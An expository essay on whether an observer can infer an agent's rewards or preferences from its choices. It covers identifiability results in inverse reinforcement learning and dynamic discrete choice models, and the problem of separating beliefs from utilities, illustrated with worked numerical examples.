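Computer scientists and economists justify the rule differently. In the computer scientists' version, the agent maximises its reward plus λ times the *entropy* of its policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. In the economists' version, the payoff of each action includes a random part that the agent sees and the observer does not, and the agent always takes the best action given what it sees. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models produce the same policy from the same reward if the random parts follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel. No record of states and actions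 could then distinguish the two models. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) favours the economists' account, on the grounds that there is no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own choices.

Cao and colleagues work out exactly which rewards fit a softmax agent's policy π in one environment. Their first theorem says that a reward f fits if and only if it has the form

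f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s),

where s′ is the next state, E averages over the states to which the action may lead, and v is any function that gives each state a number. The observer is assumed to know λ, γ and the transition probabilities.

Half of this follows from rearranging the softmax rule into λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the long-run value of being in state s. Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so the reward must have the form above, with V in place of v.

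Every v works, though this is less obvious. To show it, Cao and colleagues take any v, calculate the reward from the formula, and compare v with that reward's true value function. At the state where the true value exceeds v by the most, the equations imply that the excess is at most γ times itself. Since γ is less than 1, the excess cannot be positive. A similar argument shows that the true value never falls below v. So v is the value function of the reward it generates, and the softmax policy for that reward is π.

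### Two agents that toss a coin

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two actions, staying and moving to the other state. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.5. Carl and Bea each stay half the time and move half the time in both states. Carl's v is 0 in both states, so his reward for every action in either state is the logarithm of one half, −0.69. Bea's v is 0 in A and 2 in B.

| Action | Carl's reward | Bea's reward |
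|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Move from A to B | −0.69 | −1.69 |
| Move from B to A | −0.69 | 1.31 |
| Stay in B | −0.69 | 0.31 |

Carl tosses a coin because he doesn't care where he goes. Bea's reward does depend on where she goes. Whichever state she starts from, her reward for a step is 1 lower if she ends it in B rather than A. But her reward for the next step is then 2 higher than it would be for the same step from A. With a discount factor of 0.5, that later gain is worth 1 now, which exactly cancels the loss. So Bea tosses a coin too, and we couldn't tell her from Carl however long we watched them.

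If γ rises to 0.9, the gain of 2 is worth 1.8, which exceeds the loss by 0.8. Bea therefore heads for B about 2.2 times as often as for A, or 69 per cent of the time, while Carl still heads for each equally often.

Cao and colleagues explain the ambiguity by counting unknowns. Two states with two actions each have four unknown rewards. The policy gives only one independent number per state, the probability of moving, because the probability of staying is one minus that. This leaves two free numbers, v(A) and v(B). In general, n states with k actions each have nk rewards, and the policy gives n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n free numbers, one per state. One of these degrees of freedom is harmless, because adding the same amount to v in every state only adds a constant to the reward.

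Bea's reward is Carl's plus v(s) − γE[v(s′)]. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell studied changes of this kind in 1999, and computer scientists call them *potential shaping*. They don't affect behaviour because the added terms cancel over time. If Bea passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the terms add up to v(s₀) − γv(s₁) + γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂) + …, which leaves only v(s₀). If she starts in B, her total is 2 higher than Carl's for the same journey, and if she starts in A, it is the same as his. Her actions can't change this difference, so it doesn't affect her choices.

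Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that potential shaping is the only ambiguity in the economists' model. Two rewards give the same softmax policy in a given environment exactly when they differ by a shaping term. If an agent always takes the best action, its behaviour is also consistent with other rewards, including one for doing whatever it usually does.

The simplest choice is to set v to 0, which makes the reward λ times the logarithm of the policy. Under this reward the agent has no reason to look ahead, since every state is equally valuable. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. If we assumed this about Bea, we would infer Carl's reward.

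### A second discount factor or a second environment

Suppose the observer sees Bea, or someone with the same reward, tossing a coin when γ is 0.5 and heading for B 69 per cent of the time when γ is 0.9. Let d be the unknown difference v(B) − v(A) in the first case and D the difference in the second. The formula now gives two expressions for each comparison between rewards:

- Moving from A pays more than staying there by −0.5d according to the record at 0.5, and by 0.8 − 0.9D according to the record at 0.9.
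- Staying in B pays more than staying in A by 0.5d according to the record at 0.5, and by 0.8 + 0.1D according to the record at 0.9.

Since the reward is the same in both records, the expressions must agree. The only solution is d = D = 2, which gives Bea's reward up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. An observer who sees the softmax policies for one reward under two discount factors, or under two sets of transition probabilities, can recover the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough. They differ enough when no two non-constant functions, one for each setting, have shaping terms that match for every state and action. Matching would require solving one equation for each state and action pair with two unknowns per state, so the condition usually holds if different actions have sufficiently different effects.

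Behaviour can't fully reveal the reward if actions have no effect on the next state. Imagine a train passenger who chooses a snack at each stop. Her choices may reveal which snack she prefers at each station, but not whether she would rather be in Leeds or York, because the snack she chooses doesn't affect where the train goes. This remains true however much her patience varies.

To test the theorem, Cao and colleagues generated a random environment with ten states and five actions. They gave a computer the exact policy for a discount factor of 0.95 and had it search, from six random starting points, for a reward that would produce that policy. The rewards it found reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but none was the true reward. When they added the policy for a discount factor of 0.25, the searches consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as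 large.

The two settings should differ widely. If the observer could compare Bea only at discount factors of 0.5 and 0.51, she would head for B 50 per cent of the time at 0.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time at 0.51. The observer would need roughly 40,000 choices to be reasonably sure that the second rate was not also 50 per cent. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, about 30 choices would be enough.

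Choices do not separately identify the scale of the reward and the value of λ, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. If Bea's rewards and her λ both doubled, she would behave the same way. The theorem avoids Amin and Singh's ambiguity of scale only because the observer already knows λ.

An observer can't adjust a person's discount factor at will, so comparing two discount factors usually means comparing two people, one more patient than the other, and assuming that they want the same things. Their behaviour can contradict this assumption. Every reward that fits the coin tosses at a discount factor of 0.5 implies that an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses B equally often from both states. If the more patient person moves from A to B 69 per cent of the time but stays in B only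 half the time, the two people do not share a reward, or the model is wrong in some other way.

Changing the transitions lets the observer study a single agent. Suppose γ stays at 0.5, but attempts to move now fail half the time and leave the agent where it was. If Bea's rewards still depend only on her state and the action she chooses, she tries to move 42 per cent of the time from A and 58 per cent from B, while Carl still tries half the time from either state. If the extra penalty for ending a step in B instead applies only when she ends up there, failed attempts to move from A carry no extra penalty, and she goes back to trying half the time from either state.

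Ng, Harada and Russell proved this more generally. A shaping term that depends on the state where the agent actually arrives leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities. The cancelling sum shows why, and the same reasoning covers softmax agents. An observer who allows rewards to depend on the arrival state therefore cannot tell Bea from Carl by changing transitions alone. The theorem about two environments works because it assumes the reward depends only on the state and the attempted action, so the reward stays the same when the action leads somewhere else.

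### Deadlines and rewards that depend only on the state

A deadline can substitute for a second discount factor, because an agent has less future to consider as the deadline approaches. On her last step, Bea cannot collect the extra reward of 2 for starting a step in B, so she heads for B only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent on the step before. Her choices on the last step reveal the immediate reward from each action, and those on the step before reveal how she compares the two states.

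Kuno Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that an observer can recover rewards in this way when transitions are certain, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to random transitions. The reward must stay the same over time, and the observer must know what the agent receives at the deadline. If transitions are certain and the agent can remain in its starting state, the observer needs only one more step than it takes to reach the most distant state, which means two steps for Carl and Bea.

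The observer can also restrict the form of the reward, as Ng and Russell did by assuming that it depends only on the state. In the two-state example, the observer then needs only one policy. An agent that chooses by coin toss in every state and cares only about where it is must find A and B equally good, because otherwise it would move to the better one more often. The assumption excludes Bea's reward, which also depends on the action, so an observer who makes it will confidently mistake Bea for Carl.

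For environments with deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which one policy identifies a state-only reward up to a constant. Call two states linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. The condition is that every pair of states is linked, either directly or through a chain of linked pairs. It fails if daytime states always lead to night-time states and night-time states always lead to daytime states. If the discount factor γ is 0.5, the observer could then add 1 to every daytime reward and subtract 2 from every night-time reward without changing any decision, since 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.

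Some policies also rule out every state-only reward. In the two-state example, such a reward makes the agent as likely to stay in B as to move there from A. An agent that moves from A to B nine times out of ten but leaves B half the time must also care about its actions.

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine built a separation of this kind into a learning algorithm in 2018. It learns one function for the reward and another for the shaping term, in the hope that the reward will remain useful when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged ant. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, an agent trained by an earlier imitation method failed completely, while an agent using the new algorithm's reward learned to crawl. Kang shows that the algorithm's guarantee holds only if the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the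 states are sufficiently connected and training reaches an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the reward and the shaping term can become mixed again.

### Assuming the payoff of one action

Economists usually deal with the free number in each state by assuming that they know the payoff of one action there, called the *anchor action*. The method grew out of work by John Rust, who published a model of bus engine replacement in 1987, and by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who showed in 1993 how to calculate differences in long-run value from choice probabilities. Magnac and Thesmar proved that an anchor in every state identifies all the other rewards if the observer knows the discount factor and the transitions. In Kang's account of the bus model, the anchor is replacing the engine, because the model's builder specifies the cost of a new engine in advance.

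An observer can apply the three steps of Kang's proof to Bea when γ is 0.5. Suppose the observer assumes that staying gives a reward of 0 in both states.

1. Bea moves as often as she stays, so in each state the two actions have the same long-run value.
2. Under the softmax rule, the value of a state is the long-run value of staying there minus the logarithm of the probability of staying. This gives V = 0.5V + 0.69 in each state, so V is 1.39 in both.
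3. The long-run value of staying is half of 1.39, or 0.69, and by the first step moving has the same value. The state she moves to also contributes half of 1.39, which leaves an immediate reward of 0 for moving.

The observer concludes that Bea, like Carl, gets the same reward for everything. This fits her behaviour perfectly but is wrong, because staying in B gives her a reward 1 higher than staying in A. The observer would also expect her to keep tossing a coin if her discount factor rose to 0.9, when she would head for B 69 per cent of the time. If the observer had assumed rewards of 0 for staying in A and 1 for staying in B, the same three steps would have given her true reward.

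Kang describes the anchor as "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Kang is right that the assumption does not limit the behaviour the model can fit, since every softmax policy can be explained by a reward that satisfies it. But unlike choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit, setting the wrong payoff for the anchor will make some forecasts for new environments wrong, and the observer cannot detect the error from the original record. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car that learns its reward from city traffic. If the learned reward mixes what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may drive well in the city and badly in the countryside.

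An anchor is easier to defend when something outside the choices supports it. Rawat and Rust report a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who read fiction in instalments. The anchor is giving up on the story, which the researchers assume has zero reward and leads to no further rewards. This is plausible as long as the value of doing something else stays constant. If readers have better alternatives at weekends, giving up is more rewarding on a Saturday than on a Monday, and the estimates will wrongly show a change in how much they enjoy the story.

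Van der Laan and colleagues show that it is enough for the observer to know, for each state, an average of the rewards weighted by any fixed policy, rather than the payoff of a particular action. The anchor is the special case in which one action has all the weight. The observer could instead assume that the rewards in each state sum to zero, which is convenient but no easier to justify. More usefully, if another study recorded the actual payoffs of actions chosen according to a known rule, the observer could use the measured averages instead of an assumption.

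### Identifying the discount factor

All these methods need the discount factor γ, and one policy in one environment does not reveal it. Cao and colleagues' formula yields a reward that fits the policy for every γ between 0 and 1, so an agent that seems to sacrifice something now for the future may enjoy the sacrifice itself. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known for this reason.

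Information about the reward can help to identify the discount factor. If the observer already knew Bea's rewards, they could tell from her choices how patient she was. She would head for B 27 per cent of the time if she cared nothing for the future, 50 per cent with a discount factor of 0.5, and 69 per cent with one of 0.9. Partial knowledge of the rewards can also be enough. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 result by Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord that certain restrictions on rewards identify the discount factor if the agent's beliefs about transitions are correct. They also cite 2024 work by Yao and colleagues that identifies both the rewards and the discount factors by observing experts with different planning horizons.

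### How many demonstrations it takes

These theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly, but a real observer has to estimate it from a finite number of demonstrations. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study an observer who assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance from other cars, and wants to find the weights. They prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. They also show that no method can do much better when each action in a given state has only one possible outcome and the model is correct.

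This is far faster than the guarantee Chambers and colleagues gave for gambles, but the two guarantees measure error differently, and the faster one depends on much stronger assumptions. The observer must know the relevant features, the softmax rule and the environment.

In 2025, Enoch Kang, Hema Yoganarasimhan and Lalit Jain proposed a method that doesn't require estimating transition probabilities. It trains two neural networks, one for the long-run value of each action and one for the expected value of the next state, and calculates the reward from the difference. Rawat and Rust report that it provably converges if the networks are flexible enough to represent the true functions, but it still needs an anchor action.

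Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantee does not remove the ambiguity either. They weight errors by how strongly the demonstrations respond to each change in the reward, so if two sets of reward weights lead to the same behaviour, the difference between them adds nothing to the measured error. With Carl and Bea at a discount factor of 0.5, that error could fall to zero while the observer still could not tell which of them had produced the demonstrations.

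## The case that partial knowledge of the utility is enough

An observer may not need to tell Bea from Carl. As long as their discount factor stays at 0.5, a forecast based on Carl's reward is right for Bea too. The ambiguity matters only when the observer wants to know something that differs between them, such as what each would do with a discount factor of 0.9. On this view, the useful question is which differences between utility functions matter for the observer's purpose, and whether the data are enough to identify them.

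### Matching the data to the purpose

Skalse and colleagues turn the idea into a test. They sort all the candidate reward functions into groups in two ways, and call each sorting an *invariance partition*. In the first partition, two rewards share a group if they would produce the same data, however much the observer collected. In the second, they share a group if they lead to the same answer to the observer's question. The data are sufficient if every group in the first partition lies wholly inside a group in the second, because any reward that fits the data then leads to the right answer. In symbols, if f(R) is the data that reward R would produce and g(R) is the answer, then f(R₁) = f(R₂) must imply g(R₁) = g(R₂).

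Suppose an observer has five candidate rewards for Nadia, who is choosing fruit. The last column of the table shows whether she would swap a banana for a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of an apple and a 60 per cent chance of a cherry.

| Candidate | Apple, banana, cherry | Takes from full bowl | Takes if apples run out | Accepts gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | apple | banana | no |
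| 2 | 13, 12, 11 | apple | banana | no |
| 3 | 9, 4, 1 | apple | banana | yes |
| 4 | 3, 1, 2 | apple | cherry | yes |
| 5 | 1, 3, 2 | banana | banana | no |

If Nadia takes an apple from the full bowl, candidates 1 to 4 all fit. The observer can predict what she will take from the next full bowl, but not what she will do when the apples run out. Observing her choices from every pair of fruits would rule out candidate 4 and settle that question. It would not settle whether she accepts the gamble, because candidates 1 and 3 rank the fruits in the same order. If she follows a softmax rule with a λ of 1, the observer can also tell these two apart by how often she takes an apple over a banana, which is 73 per cent of the time under candidate 1 and 99 per cent under candidate 3. The observer still cannot distinguish candidates 1 and 2, but they imply the same answer to all three questions.

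Sometimes each of two data sources can distinguish candidates that the other can't. Nadia's choices from a full bowl can't distinguish candidate 4 from the first three, and her choices from a bowl without apples can't distinguish candidate 5 from the first three. An observer who sees her choose from both bowls can distinguish both candidates from the first three. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of this kind always leaves less ambiguity than either one alone. They add that most common data sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so an observer may learn more from a second environment than from a second kind of data.

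### What each kind of data leaves open

Many rewards depend on where an agent ends up as well as on what it tries to do. For example, a forager can stay at home, which is worth 0 to her, or set out along a foggy path that leads to an orchard 80 per cent of the time and a marsh the other 20 per cent. Her day ends wherever the path takes her. If the orchard is worth 10 and the marsh −10, setting out is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average. If the orchard is worth 5 and the marsh 10, the average is also 6, since 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.

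Skalse and colleagues call a change from one of these rewards to the other *S′-redistribution*, where S′ is the state the agent arrives in. It shifts reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. It also permits any change to the reward for an impossible move, since such a move has no weight in the average.

The forager decides whether to set out based on the average, so her decisions can't reveal whether she likes the marsh. The paper proves that exactly two kinds of change to the utility function leave a softmax policy the same, S′-redistribution and potential shaping. If the forager instead always takes the better option, and sets out every day, the observer learns only that setting out is worth more than 0.

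Records of journeys can reveal even less about a driver's utility than the policy behind them. A skilled driver who never skids provides almost no evidence about how she values different ways out of a skid. The observer can conclude only that skidding is not attractive enough for her to seek it out.

Another source of data is comparisons, in which someone looks at two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The forager could say directly whether she would rather end up in the orchard or the marsh. If she compares every possible stretch of behaviour and makes mistakes according to a softmax rule with a known λ, her answers determine the reward for every move.

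The observer would learn less if the forager never made mistakes. He would learn only that she prefers the orchard to home and home to the marsh. That ranking fits values of 10 for the orchard and −10 for the marsh, but also 10 and −100. Setting out is worth 6 in the first case and −12 in the second, so the observer can't tell whether she should go. If she instead makes softmax mistakes with a λ of 10, she picks the marsh over staying at home 27 per cent of the time when the marsh is worth −10, and about once in 22,000 answers when it is worth −100.

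Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on the precise form of the mistakes and on unlimited data. If the forager made mistakes equally often whatever was at stake, an observer could not use them to infer how strong her preferences are.

Almost all these sources are enough for an observer to find the agent's best policy in the same environment, with error-free comparisons as the main exception. But that goal may be too modest, because learning programs often fail to find the best policy and end up with another. An observer who has only seen optimal behaviour may not know which of the remaining policies is least bad.

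### When the environment changes

Suppose a flood shifts the path, so that it now leads to the orchard only 20 per cent of the time and to the marsh otherwise. The forager's behaviour before the flood fits both of the following sets of values, but they now lead to different choices. If the orchard is worth 10 and the marsh −10, setting out is worth −6 and she should stay at home. If the orchard is worth 5 and the marsh 10, setting out is worth 9 and she should go.

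Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity has no limit. For any action whose results have changed, however slightly, and any average reward, some reward function both fits the old behaviour and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. For setting out to be worth 100 after the flood, the orchard would have to be worth about −25 and the marsh about 131. Even if the chance of reaching the orchard falls only from 80 to 79 per cent, values of 246 for the orchard and −954 for the marsh fit the old behaviour and make setting out worth −6.

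Values like these are far-fetched, and an observer who can rule them out knows much more. Suppose neither place can be worth more than 10 or less than −10. If the chance of reaching the orchard falls to 79 per cent, setting out must be worth between 5.8 and 6.05, so the forager should still go. After the flood, setting out could be worth anything from −6 to 9. A weak assumption about the size of rewards is therefore enough to tell what the forager should do after the small change, but not after the large one.

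The observer could instead assume that reward depends only on the agent's state and the action it attempts. This assumption eliminates S′-redistribution and lets Cao and colleagues recover a reward from two environments. But it does not suit the forager, because it would give her a reward of 6 for setting out even if every path led to the marsh.

### Predictions that survive

Economists call a prediction about changed conditions a *counterfactual*. Some counterfactuals are the same under every reward that fits the data, so the observer can make them without knowing which reward is the agent's.

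Partial knowledge is enough, for example, to compare policies in an unchanged environment. Van der Laan and colleagues show that an observer can do this by treating the logarithm of a softmax agent's choice probabilities as its reward, even though for Bea this gives Carl's reward. From state B, staying for ever and moving at every step are each worth −1.39 to Carl and 0.61 to Bea. The observer's estimate for Bea is therefore too low by 2 for both policies, but the estimated difference between them, zero, is correct. The estimated difference is also correct for any other pair of policies with the same starting state.

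This result also lets the observer predict how a softmax agent would adapt if some of its options disappeared, and how much value it would gain or lose. Van der Laan and colleagues have in mind a platform that withdraws a product or a hospital that restricts the treatments it offers. The method generally fails if the discount factor or the transitions change.

In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out which changes in payoffs allow reliable predictions. Their example is a firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. It pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost while it stays, and it receives a scrap value when it leaves. An economist who sees the firm's decisions and its operating profits cannot recover all three numbers, and usually sets one of them to zero. The table gives the true payoffs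 and two sets of estimates that fit the firm's behaviour equally well. The chances of entry in the table are for a time of low demand.

| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entry now | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Chance after a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
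| Chance after a 10% cut in entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

The two policies are the same, since 10 per cent of the true entry cost is 0.9, but the economist can predict only the effect of the 0.9 subsidy. The firm's decisions depend on the difference in long-run value between always being active and always being inactive. The economist can recover this difference from the record, and the government knows how much a subsidy of 0.9 would add to it. To predict the effect of a 10 per cent cut, the economist has to know the entry cost itself. If the scrap value is set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so the cut reduces a payment to the firm and acts as a tax. If the fixed cost is set to zero instead, the cut acts as a subsidy of more than 11.

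Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only a few changes to payoffs are safe whatever the transitions are. The economist can add amounts fixed in advance, multiply all payoffs by the same number or add the same amount to all of them. Removing an action is also safe if the states and the effects of the other actions stay the same. Replacing one group's entry costs with another's is usually not safe.

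Predictions about changes in transitions are usually unreliable too, but knowing part of the payoff can help. The economist in the example knows the firm's operating profit at each level of demand. If demand became equally likely to be high, medium or low every period, all three versions of the model would predict an 87 per cent chance of entry.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also study American farmland. They use resale prices to estimate the land's long-run value, and reject Paul Scott's earlier assumption that leaving land out of crops had no switching cost. They estimate that taking land out of crops costs about $2,380 an acre on average. Scott's model and theirs nevertheless predict the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in the returns from crops, so that prediction doesn't depend on the assumption. But the models predict changes in opposite directions if the cost of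 replanting rises, as it might under a fertiliser tax.

### Impatience and mistaken models

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies agents that do not discount the future by a constant factor. Some of them use *hyperbolic* discounting, which behavioural research suggests is closer to how people behave. In its simplest form, hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t).

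In the main example, joining a gym costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit one step later is 30. Before joining, a hyperbolic agent values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than the 0 she gets from staying at home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A *resolute* agent sticks to the original plan. A *naïve* one joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* one foresees this and never joins.

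Suppose Mia is naïve and follows a softmax rule with a λ of 1. She joins 73 per cent of the time and, having joined, exercises 27 per cent of the time. A friend wants to know what would be best for her if she discounted consistently, by a factor of 0.9 per step. With the rewards above, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 once she is at the gym, so the friend should tell her to exercise. But Mia might instead get a reward of 1 from joining, −1 from exercising and nothing afterwards. She would join and exercise just as often, but the friend should tell her to go home without exercising.

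Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects resolute, naïve and sophisticated agents in any environment that must eventually end and in which the agent has some control over where it goes. For any reward, another reward fits the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exceptions occur when the agent's weight on the next step, relative to the present, equals the exponential discount factor. The friend can still predict how often Mia will go to the gym.

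So far the observer has known how the agent discounts and chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens when the observer's model of behaviour is wrong. Some errors do no harm. If the observer assumes a λ twice as large as the agent's, the inferred rewards double and the best policy stays the same. But Skalse and Abate find that even small errors in the discount factor or the transitions can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

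This can happen with the discount factor, for example. Lena would pay at most 99 for an orchard that will give her fruit every day from tomorrow, for ever. Her daily discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 a day is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99 to her. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.999 multiplies the daily reward by 999, and so infers that it is only about 0.1. The error in the discount factor is less than 1 per cent, but the inferred reward is ten times too small. The two errors cancel when the observer predicts what Lena would pay for another permanent orchard, but not for one that lasts fifty days, which is worth 39 to Lena and less than 5 according to the observer.

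How much this matters again depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a program built to imitate someone can use an inaccurate reward if it helps the program copy the behaviour. A program meant to find out what the person wants needs an accurate one. They also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, published in 2021, in which mistaken models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models reduced them. But it is doubtful that the observer can learn a more accurate model from the same choices.

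### Judging whether people are better off

Critics can object that predictions are often only a means to an end. Governments want to know whether a policy will make people better off, and two people who respond to it identically may fare very differently. Rawat and Rust give this as a reason for economists to infer preferences rather than just summarise behaviour. Their example is a 2022 study of the Danish car market by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, which found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would raise revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and benefit most citizens. Forecasts of purchases and driving could establish the effects on revenue and emissions, but not whether most citizens would benefit.

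Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that an observer can sometimes predict behaviour after a change without being able to calculate the change's effect on welfare. Suppose a policy doubles all of Carl's and Bea's rewards, while λ stays at 1 and the discount factor at 0.5. Both keep tossing a coin, as the observer predicts, but the policy leaves Carl 1.39 worse off and Bea, if she starts in B, 0.61 better off.

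Defenders of partial knowledge can reply that a welfare judgement is one more purpose, with its own test of whether the data are sufficient. Some judgements pass this test. In the example of the firm, the fixed subsidy of 0.9 increases the firm's long-run value by 5.5 in all three versions of the model when the firm is out of the market and demand is low. But the estimated effect of the 10 per cent cut depends on the version used. It is −0.3 with the scrap value set to zero and 89.8 with the fixed cost set to zero.

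Even then, the economist can draw conclusions without picking an arbitrary assumption. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues calculate the full range of effects on average welfare, or on another quantity of interest, compatible with the data. They then narrow the range by adding mild assumptions one at a time, and apply the method to firms' decisions about exporting. In the entry example, an economist who was sure only that entering the market costs something could conclude that a 10 per cent cut in that cost would benefit the firm, though not by how much.

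## The case that choices cannot separate wants from beliefs and mistakes

So far the observer has mostly known what the agent believes. Ruth could see which fruits were in the bowl, and the forager knew how often the path led to the orchard. Sceptics argue that a record of choices does not justify assumptions about what the agent believes, or about how well it acts on its beliefs and wants.

### Choices depend on beliefs

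Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, takes an example from the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead, when she has only taken a sleeping potion. Since she is alive, he could have eloped with her instead. If choices define preferences, Romeo prefers death to eloping with Juliet, which is plainly false. Hausman concludes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs.

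A defender of revealed preference could describe the choice set as Romeo saw it, with eloping left out. His choice then makes sense, but the observer must know his beliefs to say what he was choosing from.

Another defence is that economists use "preference" as a technical term for whatever ranking fits the choices, and that in this sense Romeo does prefer death. Hausman replies that economists could not do their work with such a concept. When Donald Trump won the presidency, shares in private prisons rose, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing the prisons. To explain the rise, an economist has to say that investors wanted higher returns and expected these shares to provide them. Investors could choose shares but not returns, and if they had expected Trump to close the prisons, the same desire for returns would have led them to sell.

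Defining preferences by what people would choose if they had the chance does not help either. Hausman imagines giving King Charles a device with a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red button that takes it out. Nobody can predict which button he would press without knowing what he thinks the buttons do.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. But he accepts that choices can reveal preferences to an observer who takes the agent's beliefs as given. This leaves open whether the observer could also infer those beliefs from choices.

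### Bets that fit two different beliefs

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage thought an observer could separate an agent's wants from its beliefs by offering bets. Suppose Tess drives an ice-cream van that may break down tomorrow, and she is indifferent between winning £30 if it breaks down and winning £30 if it doesn't. Her indifference could mean that she thinks a breakdown has a probability of one half, or that she thinks it unlikely but would need the money more if it happened.

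| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Tess's probability of a breakdown | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Utility of an extra £30 if the van breaks down | 30 | 60 |
| Utility of an extra £30 if it doesn't | 30 | 20 |
| Expected utility of the bet on a breakdown | 1/2 × 30 = 15 | 1/4 × 60 = 15 |
| Expected utility of the bet against one | 1/2 × 30 = 15 | 3/4 × 20 = 15 |

The second account doubles every utility if the van breaks down and multiplies every utility by two thirds if it doesn't. These changes offset the change in probabilities, so both accounts predict the same choices among all possible bets on the van. Economists call a utility function *state-dependent* if the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs, as it does in the second account.

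The same trick works for any probability other than 0 and 1. If an agent assigns an event probability p, an observer can claim the probability is q by multiplying the agent's utilities by p/q if the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. This leaves the product of each probability and its utility unchanged, and the agent's choices depend only on these products.

Watching how Tess responds to new evidence may not help either. Suppose she sees a warning light that is twice as likely to come on before a breakdown as otherwise. On the first account, her odds on a breakdown rise from 1:1 to 2:1. On the second, they rise from 1:3 to 2:3, but she values the money three times as much in a breakdown. Both accounts therefore predict that she now values the bet on a breakdown twice as highly as the other bet.

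The two accounts give different advice, however. Suppose a mechanic knows that the chance of a breakdown really is one half. On the first account, the mechanic would say that the two original bets are equally good for Tess. On the second, the mechanic would tell her to bet on a breakdown, because that bet is worth 30 to her and the other only 10.

Savage avoided the problem in 1954 by using a single utility function for all states. His axioms require that an agent rank prizes in the same order in every state. Tess meets this requirement on both accounts, because she always prefers more money to less. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that state-independent utility is a "tacit convention" that the axioms do not imply. Probabilities calculated in Savage's way may therefore summarise Tess's bets perfectly without being her beliefs.

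### Events the agent can influence

From the 1960s, the Belgian economist Jacques Drèze explored a way to solve this problem by studying events that the agent can influence. Tess can make a breakdown slightly less likely by driving gently, which is a minor nuisance. Suppose she stops driving gently once an insurer promises her £200 if the van breaks down. With that payout, she must be about equally well off whether or not it breaks down.

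The observer now promises her an extra £90 if the van keeps running, so she starts driving gently again. On the first account, the insurer would have to add £90 to the £200 before she stopped driving gently. On the second, it would have to add only £30, because an extra £30 in a breakdown and an extra £90 otherwise both have a utility of 60. The observer can therefore learn from Tess's driving how much more she values money in a breakdown, and then work out her probability from her bets.

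Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that bets that make an agent equally well off whatever happens "leave their unique signature, or trace, in the pattern of choice", and that an observer who can find these bets can calculate a unique set of probabilities. Baccelli's *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021) argues that standard theories cannot properly measure beliefs from behaviour because they usually neglect both state-dependence and the agent's influence over events.

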